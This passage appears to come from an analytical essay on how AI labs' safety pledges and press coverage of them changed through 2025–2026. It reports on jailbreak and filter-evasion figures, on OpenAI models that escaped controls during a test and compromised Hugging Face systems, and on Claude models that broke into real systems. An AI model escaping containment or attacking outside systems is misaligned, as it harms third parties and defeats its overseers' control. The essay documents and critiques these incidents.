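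The Grok 4.1 card is somewhat relevant to the other condition, the 1 in 20 limit. xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions when users asked them plainly, and 20% when they added text designed to trick the filter. The model might have refused to answer some of the questions the filter missed, so the figures don't prove that xAI broke the limit. xAI had never said whether the limit applied to users trying to get around the safeguards, though they presumably pose the greater risk.

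On 30 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, xAI revised the document for the first time and renamed it. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both limits and stated that it complied with the new law. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, dropped both limits. In it, xAI undertakes to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable" based on all the available evidence.

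The change is defensible if, as AI Lab Watch argued, MASK reveals little about catastrophic risk, because a company that weighs several kinds of evidence may make better decisions than one that follows a single score. The 2026 version also covers more, including large-scale manipulation. But outsiders can no longer detect a breach by xAI by comparing two numbers. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still included MASK results that August, but there was no published limit to compare them with. By then the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had moved xAI down from fourth place to seventh.

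### The watchdogs' motives and money

In October 2025 the argument turned to the people checking the labs. In the notes to its Equity episode of 17 October, TechCrunch described the mood in Silicon Valley as "not cool to be cautious". It had mocked people who warned about AI in the notes to a 2023 podcast, but this time it mocked those who dismissed such warnings. The change suggests that by 2025 TechCrunch could question contempt for caution, though the site had not necessarily changed its mind.

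David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, had that week accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks complained that Anthropic frightened state legislators into passing laws that hurt startups. Anthropic had tried to influence the rules by endorsing SB 53, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported exempting businesses with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer to the charge of hurting startups, though it leaves open whether Anthropic expected an advantage over its larger rivals.

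During its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI had sent subpoenas to several non-profits, including The Midas Project. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding groups that opposed its restructuring and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, denied taking money from Musk. The xAI case supports his denial, because a group working for Musk would probably not have publicised his company's missed deadline.

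It is reasonable to ask who funds a watchdog. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety groups, publishes its grants, so outsiders can trace much of the money. A watchdog's funding matters less when its claim is easy to check. Anyone could open xAI's draft and find the promise of an update "within three months", regardless of who paid The Midas Project's staff. AI Lab Watch's judgement that an honesty test reveals little about catastrophe is harder to verify, so readers have more reason to consider the critic's interests as well as the argument.

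## 2026: resignations, withheld models and calls to slow down

In early February 2026, several people left the leading AI companies, and TechCrunch and Tech Brew gave their audiences quite different reasons why the departures mattered.

On 13 February, Equity's hosts discussed what the departures meant "for the AI race". TechCrunch wrote in the show notes that AI companies had been "hemorrhaging talent". Half of xAI's founding team had left, some by choice and others through "restructuring". OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, which was separate from the Superalignment team it dissolved in 2024, and had fired a policy executive who opposed its "adult mode" feature. The segment lasted about six and a half minutes and came last, after humanoid robots, fusion power and the Epstein files.

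Treating the departures as lost talent makes sense for xAI, which had only two of its eleven original co-founders left by 20 March, according to that week's notes. It makes less sense for OpenAI, which had closed the team and fired the executive itself. OpenAI had decided it could manage without them, so a reporter might want to know what work has stopped. Nothing in the notes suggests the hosts asked, though they may have.

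Tech Brew's *One exit after another* led with the warnings instead, reporting that senior safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all quit in the same week, "warning the world is in peril". That seems to be wrong about xAI. This Week in Startups, an investor-run newsletter, reported that Jimmy Ba, who was leaving xAI, had expressed no concern about safety and was looking forward to "an age of 100x productivity". If Tech Brew meant Ba, it misrepresented his views. TechCrunch avoided that mistake, but its notes left out both the departure from Anthropic and any mention of warnings.

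Two weeks later the programme gave more room to the case for regulation. Rebecca Bellan interviewed Alex Bores, a New York legislator seeking a middle position, who according to the episode notes had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. A Silicon Valley political fund with $125 million to spend on attack ads then targeted him. One of the listed topics was whether AI would go the way of social media, "largely unregulated until the damage is done". Whoever wrote that line thought it had been a mistake to leave social media unregulated, a view that an uncritical supporter of the industry would be unlikely to hold.

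### Anthropic's restricted models

On 7 April Anthropic announced that only a limited number of partners would get its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The partners would use it for their own cybersecurity research under a programme called Project Glasswing, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explained on its podcast. KQED's *Anthropic's New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed the model was in a "different league" at finding and exploiting security flaws, and too powerful to release to the public.

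TechCrunch joked about this in the Equity notes of 17 April, writing that the model was "apparently not too powerful to demo" to Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve. This is a weak objection, because Anthropic could show Powell what the model did without handing it over, and an official who worries about the stability of banks has an obvious interest in a model that might break into them.

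A week later the notes listed a discussion of why Mythos was "raising questions about both safety and marketing". By then, "unauthorized groups" had reportedly gained access to the model. Mentioning both safety and marketing is fairer than TechCrunch's talk of "self-serving theater" in 2023, because a company can hold back a dangerous product and also enjoy the publicity. Altman and Amodei gave up very little by signing the 2023 statement, whereas Anthropic gave up revenue from public sales of Mythos, at least for a time.

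In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two stronger models it had just launched, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Amazon researchers had allegedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Cybersecurity researchers signed an open letter calling the order dangerous, and Anthropic pointed out that the same jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) existed in other models. TechCrunch's *The US banned Anthropic's Fable 5 release* (2026) asks in the notes of 19 June whether this was "a genuine security concern" or the latest chapter in Anthropic's messy relationship with the Trump administration.

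Officials may have had a real worry and also acted on it more readily because they disliked Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon since at least February over how the military could use its AI. Amazon's involvement counts somewhat against a purely political explanation. Equity had discussed Amazon's $5 billion investment in Anthropic only two months earlier, so Amazon had no obvious reason to want Anthropic's newest product off the market.

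Anthropic's defence was also weaker than it sounds, because the same trick does more harm when it unlocks a more capable model. Still, if other companies' models had the same flaw, the government should have explained to the public why it had acted against only one.

The hosts also discussed what the order meant for developers who build on Anthropic's models and for anyone watching its planned share offering. This business angle is unsurprising but useful, because a startup that suddenly loses its supplier has a serious problem whatever the government's motives. TechCrunch's notes from the previous week had described several of the largest AI companies heading for the stock market at about the same time.

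One of the listed topics was why the ban "might accidentally be good for the company". This resembles the old complaint that warnings of danger advertise a product's power, but here the warning came from the government. Anthropic argued instead that the flaw in its model was common, which would be an odd argument to make if its strategy was to sell AI by frightening people.

### "Or just spooked"

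In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) describes how OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test in July bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days after the news, Altman suggested the AI industry should perhaps "pace" itself. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a petition with the same message.

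Equity covered all this in an episode with undated notes. The video version, TechCrunch's *Sam Altman isn't the only one who wants to pump the brakes* (2026), is dated Saturday 1 August. Equity normally comes out on Wednesdays and Fridays, so the audio probably appeared on Friday 31 July.

According to TechCrunch's notes, the hosts pointed out that "sloppy security" seemed as much to blame as the model. They then asked whether the industry was ready to slow down "or just spooked", and who was responsible when a model went rogue. The discussion started two minutes into the episode and ran for about eleven minutes. In April the hosts had spent two and a half minutes on Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. The subject had clearly become more prominent on the show, although airtime is a crude measure and a break-in makes a more engaging segment than a delayed release.

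Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits partly agreed with the hosts about the cause. He told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", and that better security might be a more achievable first step. He admitted that alignment, the problem of making a model's behaviour match what people want, looked much harder than his own work. In August more than 100 organisations, including Trail of Bits and Anthropic, signed an open letter released by OpenAI calling for collective action on cyberdefence.

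However, a badly isolated test explains only how a model reached the internet, not why it attacked another company once it got there. In July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests that it had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It called these failures of operations more than of alignment. After finding a fourth case in September, according to Hall, the company put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. These incidents involved Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's, so they can't establish what happened at Hugging Face, but they suggest that the hosts were wise to say "just as much" rather than "mostly".

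Altman had spoken of the industry pacing itself. *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes calls for the US government to help. Government involvement matters because the companies had a poor record of holding themselves to limits.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports on the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic and OpenAI were the companies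 backing the petition.

The grades deserve some caution. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mainly on public documents, and four of the companies didn't answer the institute's survey. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and the panel included prominent researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Mistral told Axios that the index penalised companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. A different panel might well have given Mistral a better grade. A company's removal of a promise to pause is harder to dispute, since anyone can compare the old policy with the new one.

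The companies that weakened those promises could have kept them until their competitors agreed to slow down too, although a firm that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful competitor. A petition for everyone to slow down together avoids that problem. "Just spooked" was probably too kind to the companies, because their fear seems to have lasted while their behaviour changed little. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, that the companies were going "full speed ahead" even as they practically begged for regulation or a global pause.

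### Jacob Coxon and the reporters

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

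Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who had called xAI "reckless" a year earlier, joined in, writing that AI developers in general believed their technology could cause extinction and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Saying this was much riskier than criticising a competitor, though Marks did not call Anthropic reckless.

Fortune (2026) placed the resignation among several earlier ones and noted that most such criticism had been aimed at OpenAI. A day later, Fortune (2026) mentioned the common suspicion that such warnings are advertising. Coxon had anticipated this, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) provided better evidence by reporting that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Hubinger and Marks were still employees, but it is hard to see how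 warning investors that the product might kill them would help a share offering.

VandeHei and Allen argued that it would be "reckless" not to take the insiders seriously, because they see models that the public can't, but admitted that outsiders could not validate such vague warnings. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for Fortune, Forlini (2026) objected to this vagueness, noting that Coxon had named no project to shut down, shared no emails and proposed no law. Forlini quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, since he had revealed nothing that was not already public. Forlini still thought the warning was valuable, partly because it might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

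I think Forlini is right about the post but a little harsh on its author. Coxon told Wired that he spoke out partly because of incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which anybody could read about. He also made a claim about what his colleagues believed, which Hubinger and Marks promptly confirmed. But he didn't offer a specific complaint like the one Kyle Wiggers reported in 2024 about the Superalignment team's computing power. A reporter can ask the company to respond to a complaint like that.

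Web searches turn up no Equity notes about Coxon, but they are too incomplete to show that TechCrunch ignored his resignation.

The programme returned to the larger subject in September, when Bellan interviewed Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who doubts that people could control superintelligence. The notes to TechCrunch's *Superintelligence is coming. Should we let it?* include the Hugging Face breach among recent incidents "demonstrating the potential dangers" of systems more capable than humans. The next question in the notes is what happens "when we can't reliably control what these systems do", where a sceptic would have written "if". Inviting Leahy doesn't mean agreeing with him, and a programme has to give listeners a reason to hear its guest. Even so, the notes are much less dismissive than the earlier "blowhards".

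Equity's autumn episodes also included a live discussion at Disrupt called "Who's the sheriff in AI's wild west?", which TechCrunch listed alongside interviews about AI assistants and ageing software. On 13 November TechCrunch promised listeners a discussion of how much Anthropic's seven founders could cash out in the share offering.
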